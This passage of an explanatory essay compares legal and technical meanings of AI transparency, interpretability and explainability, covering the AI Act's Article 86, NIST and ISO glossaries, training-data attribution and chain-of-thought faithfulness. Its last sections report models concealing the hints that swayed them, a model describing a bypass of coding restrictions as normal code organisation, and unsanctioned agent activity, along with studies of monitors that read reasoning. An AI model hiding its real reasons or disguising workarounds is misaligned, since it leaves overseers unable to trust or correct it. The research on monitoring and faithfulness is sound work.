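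None of this makes the summary unfit for its stated purpose. A newspaper may be able to use it to find out whether a developer trained a model on the newspaper's archive. But it would not answer the loan applicant's question, and the formula used to refuse her loan has no public summary because it is not a general-purpose model. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its training data "when appropriate", but those instructions go to the deployer.

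### Article 86 and the GDPR

Article 86 is the only provision in the table that entitles the applicant to an explanation of her own case. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right differs in scope from the GDPR right in several ways.

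| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Applies at least when a computer decides without real human judgement | Applies even when a person decides, if the decision rests on the system's output |
| Field | Any | The uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
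| Who explains | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, in this case the bank |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 thus covers many decisions that fall outside the GDPR right because a person took part. It is unclear how much a decision must depend on the system's output, since the article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, while Recital 171 refers to decisions "based mainly" on one. If the loan officer treated the score as one factor among five, the decision might fall within the article's wording but not the recital's.

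*Transparency towards Stakeholders* interprets the right as requiring the deployer to explain the role of AI and what was decided, but not the logic behind the decision. This narrow reading has some support in the text, because "logic" appears in the GDPR but not in Article 86. Taken strictly, though, it would let the bank reply only that a model had scored the application and an officer had refused it because of the score, which would leave the applicant with little to dispute.

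Recital 171 counts against such a narrow reading, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The EU's highest court used similar reasoning about the GDPR in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which came after the training text. "Main elements" therefore probably includes the factors that counted most, which here are the two late payments, but it may not include how the formula combined them with income and debts.

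The decision in question is also the bank's, not the model's. Suppose the officer was ready to make an exception for an applicant with 494 points but changed her mind because she doubted the payslips. Her doubt would be a main element of the decision, and analysing the formula would not reveal it. Article 86 may therefore require the bank to include a person's reasons in its explanation, which it could obtain only by asking the officer or keeping a record.

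Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. If a loan refusal was fully automated, the GDPR already gives the applicant that right. If a person took part in the decision, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does, so Article 86 may add very little for an ordinary borrower. It matters more in fields without such a law. For example, a recruiter might use a program's ranking but seriously consider each candidate before rejecting one. The GDPR right probably wouldn't cover that decision, but Article 86 could.

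### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This was six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the classification of high-risk systems and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26. The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

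The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use the right. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring by name, and that lawmakers postponed three sections individually and would have included Article 86 if they had meant to delay it.

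Her argument fits the list of postponed provisions better, but the amended Article 111(2) creates another obstacle. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to operators only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this also exempts the bank's current formula from Article 86, possibly for years. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

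In its guidelines on Article 50, the Commission interprets the exemption more narrowly, limiting it to "the requirements and obligations for high-risk AI systems", so Article 50 still applies to older systems. The phrase resembles the headings of Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III. If it refers only to those sections, Article 86 is outside the exemption too. But it could also cover every duty that arises because a system is high-risk, including the duty in Article 86. The Commission does not discuss Article 86 there.

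A borrower refused credit in December 2026 can avoid this dispute by relying on the GDPR or the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. The rejected job candidate may have no such alternative, so whether she gets an explanation could depend on the start date.

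## Do official glossaries agree with one another?

The AI Act doesn't define the three words, so a company that has to use one of them in a contract may borrow a definition from a standard or an official guide. Many of these definitions differ only in scope. But NIST, the US government's standards agency, almost swaps the meanings that interpretability and explainability have in much of machine learning.

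### NIST's definitions

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, argued that explainability and interpretability are different. An explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, usually in technical detail and often to help somebody improve the system. An interpretation gives the meaning of the output, in light of what the system is for and what its user wants. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

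Broniatowski took this distinction from psychology. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people hold information in several forms at once, from exact details to a simple "gist", and prefer to base decisions on the simplest form that still captures a meaningful difference. Someone considering a trip to the beach wants to know whether there is "essentially no chance of rain", not a probability to four decimal places. Extra detail can even be a hindrance. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which a model with only a few features did not improve people's predictions and may have made it harder for them to correct the model's mistakes.

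NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. That information can include the training data, the structure of the model, and who made which decisions.

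NIST summarises the three words as answers to three questions. For the refused loan applicant, they might look like this:

- Transparency (what happened): the bank's formula scored her application and the bank refused it.
- Explainability (how): the sum that ends in 494, and the comparison with 520.
- Interpretability (why, and what it means to the user): her late payments suggest that she might not repay, so the bank should not lend to her.

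The agency is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of this concerns the three definitions, though the revision could change them too. (Even "artificial intelligence" is no longer a settled term in US government documents. In its framework for bank examiners, the bank regulator OCC (2026) calls it "super intelligence", citing an executive order.)

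### What a buyer would receive

In machine learning, "interpretable" often describes the model itself. Rudin, for example, reserves the word for models designed to be readable, and calls models that imitate a black box "explanations". Broniatowski quotes Rudin's definitions before proposing different ones. Mechanistic interpretability research would count as explainability under NIST's definitions, because it describes the computation inside a network.

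Suppose the invented bank buys a scoring system under a contract that requires the system to be "interpretable". A supplier who follows Rudin might deliver a formula like the bank's present one. The bank could work out any score by hand and see that employment history doesn't affect it. But the supplier would not have to tell the loan officer how to interpret a score of 494.

A supplier who follows NIST could deliver a large neural network with a well-designed screen. The screen might show that the applicant is 26 points below the pass mark, that borrowers with such scores often fail to repay, and that the main concern is her two late payments. The loan officer could use this information immediately, but nobody at the bank could follow how the network calculated the score.

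If the contract said "explainable" instead, the supplier who follows NIST would have to give the bank a description of the mechanism, while the one who follows Rudin could offer the neural network with SHAP scores.

The misunderstanding would do the bank little harm if it received the formula, because its staff could write the guidance for loan officers themselves. It would be more serious if the bank wanted to check the calculation and received the neural network, because a better screen would not make the network easier to follow.

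The reversal applies to only part of machine learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability is closer to NIST's than to Rudin's, because it depends on what a person understands rather than the model's form.

### Which word covers the reason for a refusal?

Broniatowski's longer example is a rejected application to rent a home. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because she has no rental history, and from this she can also see what to do. The explanation gives the numbers in the model, applies them to her data and shows that the result falls below the threshold. It would not necessarily draw attention to her rental history, although an expert might see from the numbers that it was important.

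But Broniatowski also imagines a person explaining the rejection by saying, "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history." Most people would call that an explanation, and it contains much the same information as the interpretation. The complex formula that the EU's highest court found insufficient could be a good explanation in Broniatowski's sense.

Broniatowski includes accuracy in the definition of an explanation but not in that of an interpretation. The bank's reason, "short employment history", is simple enough for an applicant to understand and act on, but it is false. NIST would presumably not want a bank to give false reasons, but a buyer who needs true ones would be wise to ask for evidence about the mechanism as well. In American credit law, Regulation B, which Broniatowski quotes, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for a refusal and accurately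 describe the factors "actually considered or scored", so the bank's letter would break the law.

NIST has also published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), known as IR 8312. Its principles are:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
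- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The accuracy principle is what researchers call faithfulness. In Broniatowski's report, a system can be explainable regardless of what its output means to the person making the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the principle about meaning. NIST recommends both reports in the same sentence, as reading on interpretability.

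### The international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish an AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. It defines an explainable system as one that can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand, and ETSI reproduces this definition. For the refused applicant, those factors would include the two late payments. The definition covers both what influenced the output and whether a person can make sense of it, which NIST treats separately. The standard has a heading each for explainability and transparency, but none for interpretability (ISO/IEC, 2022).

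ISO/IEC (2025) dealt with the confusion more directly in a technical specification, TS 6254. Its introduction attributes the field's "terminological inconsistency" to the number of communities involved. The specification adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term for a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. NIST, by contrast, uses "interpretability" for the question of "why". A note in TS 6254 adds that explainability methods include those that help people form interpretations, so both suppliers in the bank's example could say that they offered explainability.

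The specification is meant to help companies comply with regulations whichever word the regulators have used. A broad term suits this purpose but is less informative. The contents list of ISO/IEC (2025) includes error analysis, legible models, "rationale generation" and "data explanation" among the approaches to explainability. A supplier who promises a method from TS 6254 has therefore not told the buyer what kind of question the method will answer.

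Readers also have to pay to check most of the wording. The free preview of TS 6254 ends after the definition of explainability, and the full text costs 204 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). The preview of ISO/IEC 22989 ends before the section on trustworthiness terms. NIST's reports are free.

### The European definitions

The European edition of the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC (2023), is identical to the international one. A European standard on transparency, EN ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), followed in 2025. It sets out a common structure for disclosures about AI systems and models, with headings such as intended purpose, limitations, inputs and logging. It gives companies a vocabulary for what they disclose but does not prescribe how to disclose it.

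Neither standard determines what the AI Act requires. The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards written for that purpose, and their delay helped to postpone the high-risk rules. Companies can use the ISO/IEC definitions in the meantime, but the Act presumes compliance only when a company follows standards listed in the EU's Official Journal or special specifications from the Commission.

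The 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group, which the AI Act refers to in its preamble, use transparency as the broadest term. According to *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, transparency in the guidelines covers explainability, traceability and communication (such as telling people that AI is involved). NIST, by contrast, treats transparency and explainability as distinct characteristics that support each other.

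Genovesi and colleagues presented their comparison at SAIA 2024, a symposium on assessing AI. They examined seven documents:

- the expert group's guidelines
- the AI Act
- ISO/IEC 22989
- a framework for classifying AI systems from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries
- a specification from VDE, a German engineering association
- a guideline from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation
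- IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethics in system design, which is not specific to AI.

The researchers marked each document yes, no or unclear on 24 criteria. One was whether the document defines transparency or a closely related concept. The others concerned the stage of a system's life, the kind of information and the audience. They included whether transparency covers explaining particular outputs, and whether people who are affected by the system but don't use it should receive information. At least two researchers analysed each document, and a larger group settled disagreements.

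Genovesi and colleagues found that the definition of transparency was unclear or missing in three of the seven documents (OECD, VDE and Fraunhofer). All except IEEE 7000 treated explaining outputs as part of transparency. According to all seven, different audiences need different information, but only four named testing or auditing organisations as an audience. Only the AI Act and the VDE specification clearly addressed regulators.

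ISO/IEC 22989 was the only document that did not name people affected by a system they don't use as an audience, and the only one that clearly lacked a requirement to disclose that a system uses AI. A bank that relied on that standard alone to define transparency might prepare thorough documentation for its staff without telling the loan applicant anything.

The researchers concluded that no two of the documents had a completely compatible conception of transparency. This is a strict standard, because two documents could agree on 23 of the 24 criteria and still not be completely compatible. A "no" means only that a document does not mention something, not that it rejects it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the documents cover different things, but weak evidence that they contradict one another.

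The study also could not have revealed the reversal between NIST and machine learning, because none of its seven documents came from NIST and its criterion about definitions also accepted a definition of explainability or traceability if the document used the word in a closely related sense. Genovesi and colleagues call their work a pilot study and attribute some of the differences to the documents' purposes and ages. They argue that the differences make a shared understanding harder to reach, but they did not test whether the differences had led anyone to a wrong decision.

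### A law firm's scheme

In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the American law firm Debevoise observes that many official definitions are inconsistent and offers clients its own. It defines transparency as disclosing that people are dealing with AI or with content made by AI. It defines interpretability as how understandable, meaningful and helpful an output is for its intended user, and explainability as how easily someone can understand the process that produced the output.

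Debevoise illustrates transparency and interpretability with the cover picture for its article, which one of its lawyers made with ChatGPT. The firm was transparent because it disclosed the use of AI. The picture was interpretable because the lawyer had revised it until it conveyed the right message. But nobody knew why the model had chosen the font or the colours, so Rudin would not call the model interpretable.

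The law firm then divides explainability into five kinds. For the refused loan, they would be:

- Process explainability: what the people and the AI each did. A clerk entered the figures, the formula scored them, and a language model wrote the letter.
- Design explainability: the model's purpose, training and main features. The formula scores three features, and the bank fitted it to the records of earlier borrowers.
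- Data explainability: what data the bank used to train and operate the model, where they came from, and why they are suitable.
- Model explainability: the inner workings that caused the output, which here means the sum.
- Rationale explainability: the factors that weighed most heavily, such as the two late payments. (This is not the same as a self-generated rationale.)

This is more useful than a single definition, because a client can ask for one kind and not another. But "data explainability" still has several meanings. Debevoise defines it mostly in terms of provenance and suitability. The firm says it would struggle to provide data explainability for the cover picture, partly because it does not know which data the model relied on to create it. Finding that out would require training-data attribution. In an example about hiring a law student, the term refers to the information the firm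 considered about the candidate, which is input data.

Debevoise argues that most decisions by generative AI can already be explained about as well as human ones. American law entitles a refused mortgage applicant to the main reasons, not a full account of how every factor combined, which a loan officer could not give for her own thinking either. This is a fair point about what the law requires, but the main reasons still have to be the real ones. In its example of a program that scores CVs, the firm assumes that the program can identify the two factors that weighed most, which is the difficult part for a large neural network.

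### Contradictions and differences of scope

The table lists meanings and shows which word each source uses for them. An empty cell means that no source compared here clearly uses the word that way.

| What is meant | Who calls it transparency | Who calls it interpretability | Who calls it explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI is involved | Debevoise; AI Act, Article 50; EU expert group, as one part | | |
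| Information about the system and how people built it | NIST; ISO/IEC 12792; Germany's BSI | | Debevoise ("design" and "data") |
| A record of what happened and who was responsible | NIST; EU expert group, as one part | | ETSI; Debevoise ("process") |
| The mechanism that produced the output | Preece and colleagues | Researchers in mechanistic interpretability; Rudin, if the model is readable by design | Broniatowski; NIST; Debevoise ("model") |
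| A second model that imitates a black box | | | Rudin |
| The main reasons for an output, in terms people understand | EU expert group, as one part | NIST | ISO/IEC 22989; ISO/IEC TS 6254; Debevoise ("rationale") |
| What the output means for the person who uses it | AI Act, Article 13 | Broniatowski; NIST; Debevoise | |

Two definitions contradict each other if something meets one but fails the other, and more documentation would not change that. The neural network with the well-designed screen is interpretable under NIST's and Debevoise's definitions, but not under Rudin's. A complex formula with no commentary can be an explanation under Broniatowski's definition, but it does not make a system explainable under ISO/IEC 22989, because most people could not understand it. ETSI's and the BSI's definitions of transparency also conflict, because they treat withheld information differently.

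Most of the other differences are in scope. The expert group includes explainability in transparency and NIST keeps them separate, but a bank could satisfy both by supplying a notice, a log, documentation and the reasons for its decisions. Most of the gaps that Genovesi and colleagues found are similar, because a company can usually add the missing item.

A difference in scope can still have large consequences when a contract requires a "transparent" scoring system without defining the word. A supplier who follows Debevoise's definition could comply with a single sentence telling applicants that AI is involved. A buyer who had the expert group's guidelines in mind would also expect the log and the reasons for each refusal.

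## Is tracing an answer to its data the same as asking the model for its reasons?

Someone who asks for what Debevoise calls "data explainability" may want training-data attribution, to find out which data a model relied on for a particular output. Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much easier, but the self-generated rationale it writes is evidence about something different. Researchers test an attribution by changing the training data and retraining the model, and they usually test a rationale by changing the trained model's input.

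### What removing one record would change

Training-data attribution starts from the leave-one-out effect, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe as the change in a model's behaviour when developers remove one training example and retrain the model without it:

effect of an example = behaviour of the model trained without it − behaviour of the model trained on everything

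The behaviour can be any number that someone wants to explain, such as a prediction or the probability of a word.

A made-up model predicts how many days late a new borrower will pay. It uses no information about the borrower and predicts the average of five earlier records, whose labels are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, so its prediction is 5 days.

| Label removed | New prediction | Actual change | Influence-function estimate |
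|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.75 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 5.25 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The record labelled 11 has the most influence. But if the new borrower has the same age, job and income as the person who paid 4 days late, a search for the most similar record would find the record labelled 4, which has only a sixth as much influence. In most real models, similar examples tend to have more influence, so the two methods would agree more often than they do here, but they still measure different things. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for text, where attribution is meant to measure causal influence rather than word overlap.

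The model used the record labelled 5 in its sum like all the others, but the record has no "influence" in the narrow sense of the word, because removing it changes nothing.

### Influence functions

Retraining is the most direct way to measure leave-one-out effects, but it takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of leaving out each of 50 examples from a training set of only 1,024 pieces of text. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the experiment was repeated with 50 random seeds. This took 2,550 training runs.

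Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger and colleagues give the formula as:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

- z is the training example, and z′ is the query, meaning the case that someone wants to explain.
- θ\* stands for all the numbers inside the trained model.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example.
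- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list of how quickly the loss would change if each of the model's numbers increased slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves around θ\*. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into an estimate of how far the model's numbers would move without it.
- ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that multiplying everything together gives a single score.

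A positive score means the model would probably do worse on the query without the training example. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in loss.

The invented model contains one number, θ\* = 5. If its loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the record labelled 11 is 5 − 11 = −6, and H is 1. The query's gradient is also 1, because we are explaining the prediction rather than a loss, and the prediction is θ. The score is −6, and dividing by five records gives −1.2, compared with a true effect of −1.5. The formula extrapolates from a very small reduction in a record's weight to its complete removal, which makes every estimate in the table a fifth too small, though the estimates still rank the records correctly.

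Large neural networks are less cooperative. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a network for that long. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. The Hessian is also too big. For a model with a billion numbers, it would have a billion billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways around this:

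- GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from how gradients vary together across training examples and queries.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature of the network's layers with products of much smaller tables.

All three methods use compressed gradients, scaled so that a few extreme examples don't dominate. After this scaling, the scores can rank examples but no longer estimate the size of a change.

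### How well attribution works on language models

To test attribution methods, researchers need cases where they know which documents a model learned something from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created such cases by further training an existing language model on invented facts. In one task, the model learned about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. It could have learned each value only from the documents about that function, so a good method should rank those documents first.

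Most methods did badly, especially when several documents contained the same fact. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added decoys that copied the format of the test question but described irrelevant functions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

They also tried two kinds of similarity search. Comparing the model's internal representations of the question and the documents worked poorly throughout, but ordinary keyword search worked well because each invented function had a distinctive name. Similarity search can therefore be a good way to find a fact's source when the source shares rare words with the question, though it doesn't measure influence.

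Yu and colleagues found that the important evidence in a document was usually in a few words, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. The standard loss made this worse. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient of the standard loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. At p = 0.99, it is a hundred times smaller, so the words that the model has learned best count for very little as evidence.

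Switching the loss to log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one dataset with decoys, a simple comparison of gradients went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. The switch to log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark with facts the researchers had not invented.

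Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on models trained from scratch, which is closer to how developers build language models. They removed the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern and trained a second model without them. If only the first model got a test question right, the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the fact or pattern:

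| What the model had learned | Best result among the three methods |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Correct word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

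These results are better than they look, because a sentence without the exact pattern can still help the model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" is some evidence for "The boy hurt himself". With facts, it is harder to tell useful evidence from errors. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

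The sentence that states a fact is not always the one that led the model to its answer. A sentence that mentions only Paris might influence the model by making it more likely to answer "Paris" in general. Removing the sentences that support facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, which suggests that models can get many facts right in less direct ways.

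These models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion words and word fragments, and the rankings relied on knowing the right answer and a matching wrong one, which a user would not know. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. For now, attribution is better for finding records to investigate than for proving that a particular record caused an answer.

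Developers can also build attribution into a model from the start. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), a post from the company Guide Labs, describes language models that break down each predicted word into contributions from a handful of "prototypes", each representing a cluster of similar training examples. The largest model has 1.6 billion parameters, and the models perform within 5% of ordinary ones on standard tests. Attribution is fast because the models produce the breakdown along with the prediction. But a cluster's contribution does not show what would happen if developers removed one of its examples and retrained the model.

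### Citations and provenance records

When a chatbot cites a document, it is usually one that search software found and added to the language model's input before the chatbot answered. Such a citation is not a training-data attribution, and the model may never have encountered the document in training.

Suppose the bank's letter-writing model retrieves the bank's lending policy, which lets officers consider how long an applicant has been employed. The model writes that the employment history was too short and cites the policy. The quotation may be accurate, but the bank refused the loan based on the formula, which doesn't include employment. The citation is therefore no evidence of why the applicant scored 494.

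The citation may not even show where the model got the sentence. The model could have learned from its training data that refusal letters mention employment, and then cited the policy because it fitted the sentence. To test this, someone could remove the policy from the input and generate the letter several more times. If employment history disappeared from the letters, the policy probably influenced the wording.

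A provenance record, like those called for in the AI Controls Matrix, could list the source and licence of all five late-payment records without showing that the 11 mattered most.

For the sentence about employment history, the different kinds of evidence might be:

| Evidence | What it might contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data attribution | Web pages that made the model more likely to write the sentence | Train the model again without those pages |
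| Citation | The paragraph of the lending policy in the model's input | Read the paragraph, then generate the letter without it |
| Provenance record | The source and licence of all the training data | Compare files with hashes, logs and contracts |
| Self-generated rationale | "Lenders value stable employment." | Change the input and compare the model's answers with its stated reasons |

A language model can also name the websites it supposedly learned from. That is another self-generated rationale, and checking it would take training-data attribution.

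### Does the model admit to using a hint?

The best-known test of whether a rationale is faithful adds a hint to a question. Suppose a language model approves a loan application, and researchers then resubmit the application with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model now refuses and its rationale mentions only the applicant's debts, the rationale probably omits what changed the decision. Training-data attribution would not uncover the note either, because the note was not in the training data.

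*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the answers that language models of the time gave, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, the study used six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation can still be incomplete.

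Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, including flagship models from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. When the hint was a user's opinion, the average share was 53.9%.

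In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer, as a loan applicant normally would, usually sees no mention of the hint. Even a user who asks to see the reasoning may get only a summary, which is all that OpenAI's reasoning models provide, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

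The percentages depend on who or what judges whether a text "acknowledges" a hint. Three automatic methods applied to Young's cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That variation makes small differences between models meaningless, but it is too small to explain the gap between 39.7% and 89.9%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that language models can give different answers and explanations when someone asks the same question twice. Some answers that seem to follow a hint may therefore have changed by chance. Young used settings that reduce this randomness, and researchers can also repeat each question.

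Hint tests detect only one type of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

- The model settles on an answer and then produces reasons for it. Hint tests can reveal this.
- The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can remove or alter parts of the chain of thought and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
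- The model encodes information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether the model then does worse.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results on faithfulness, but Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports tests for all three types.

### Can an explanation predict what the model will do?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests will become less informative as models improve, because better models are less easily misled. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

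In their experiment, a language model first judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would judge a patient who differed in one or two respects, both with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

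If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, for instance, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 25%.

The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not guess.

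But about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all the predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This test is less strict than requiring an exact match with the computation. As Rudin argued about imitations of COMPAS, an explanation can predict a model's decisions well while citing different information from what the model uses. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know what the model will do next, but it is less satisfactory for an applicant who wants to know what counted against her.

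### Imperfect reasons can still help a monitor

Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it omits much of the underlying computation. For example, if an agent's chain of thought includes a plan to delete files without permission, a security team can respond.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence for this. OpenAI had another model monitor GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and compared the monitor's judgements with known facts about what Astra had done. Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also believes that such monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught unsanctioned activity by its agents in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

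The advantage is getting less dependable. In the same tests, Astra's chains of thought were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter and more often almost empty. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same trick as normal code organisation. In tests where a patient's opinion influenced medical answers, Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion, but its final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. A model's stated reasons may therefore become more faithful in one part of its output and less faithful in another.

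Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether a rationale is faithful and whether a monitor can use it are separate questions. In one of their studies, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. They gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury classified 42% of the analyses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Because the jury had all the information it needed, its failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

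In another study, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result didn't show whether the written reasoning had helped the monitor or whether it was faithful.

### The AI Explainability Scorecard

An overall grade can also hide whether an explanation is faithful. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025), a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, rates AI systems from 1 to 5 on five criteria and averages the scores. The criteria include comprehensibility (whether people without technical training can use the explanation), accessibility (whether it is easy to obtain) and optimization clarity (whether it helps engineers improve the system).

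| | Nearest-neighbour model | Neural network | Transformer | Large language model | Language model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Comprehensibility | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Consistency | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Accessibility | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Optimization clarity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Novack scores language models 3.0 and transformers 2.6, although the language models in question are transformers. The scores differ because Novack rates technical analyses of the network for transformers, such as maps of which words it connects, but chains of thought for language models. Novack rates chains of thought as very easy to read and obtain but not very faithful.

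Language models came out ahead because they scored five for both readability and ease. Without those two criteria, transformers would average 3.3 and language models 1.7. Even if Novack had given chains of thought the lowest possible score for faithfulness, language models would still have come out ahead, with 2.8. A buyer who saw only the overall scores might conclude that asking a model for its reasons is a better way to learn how it works than examining the model itself.

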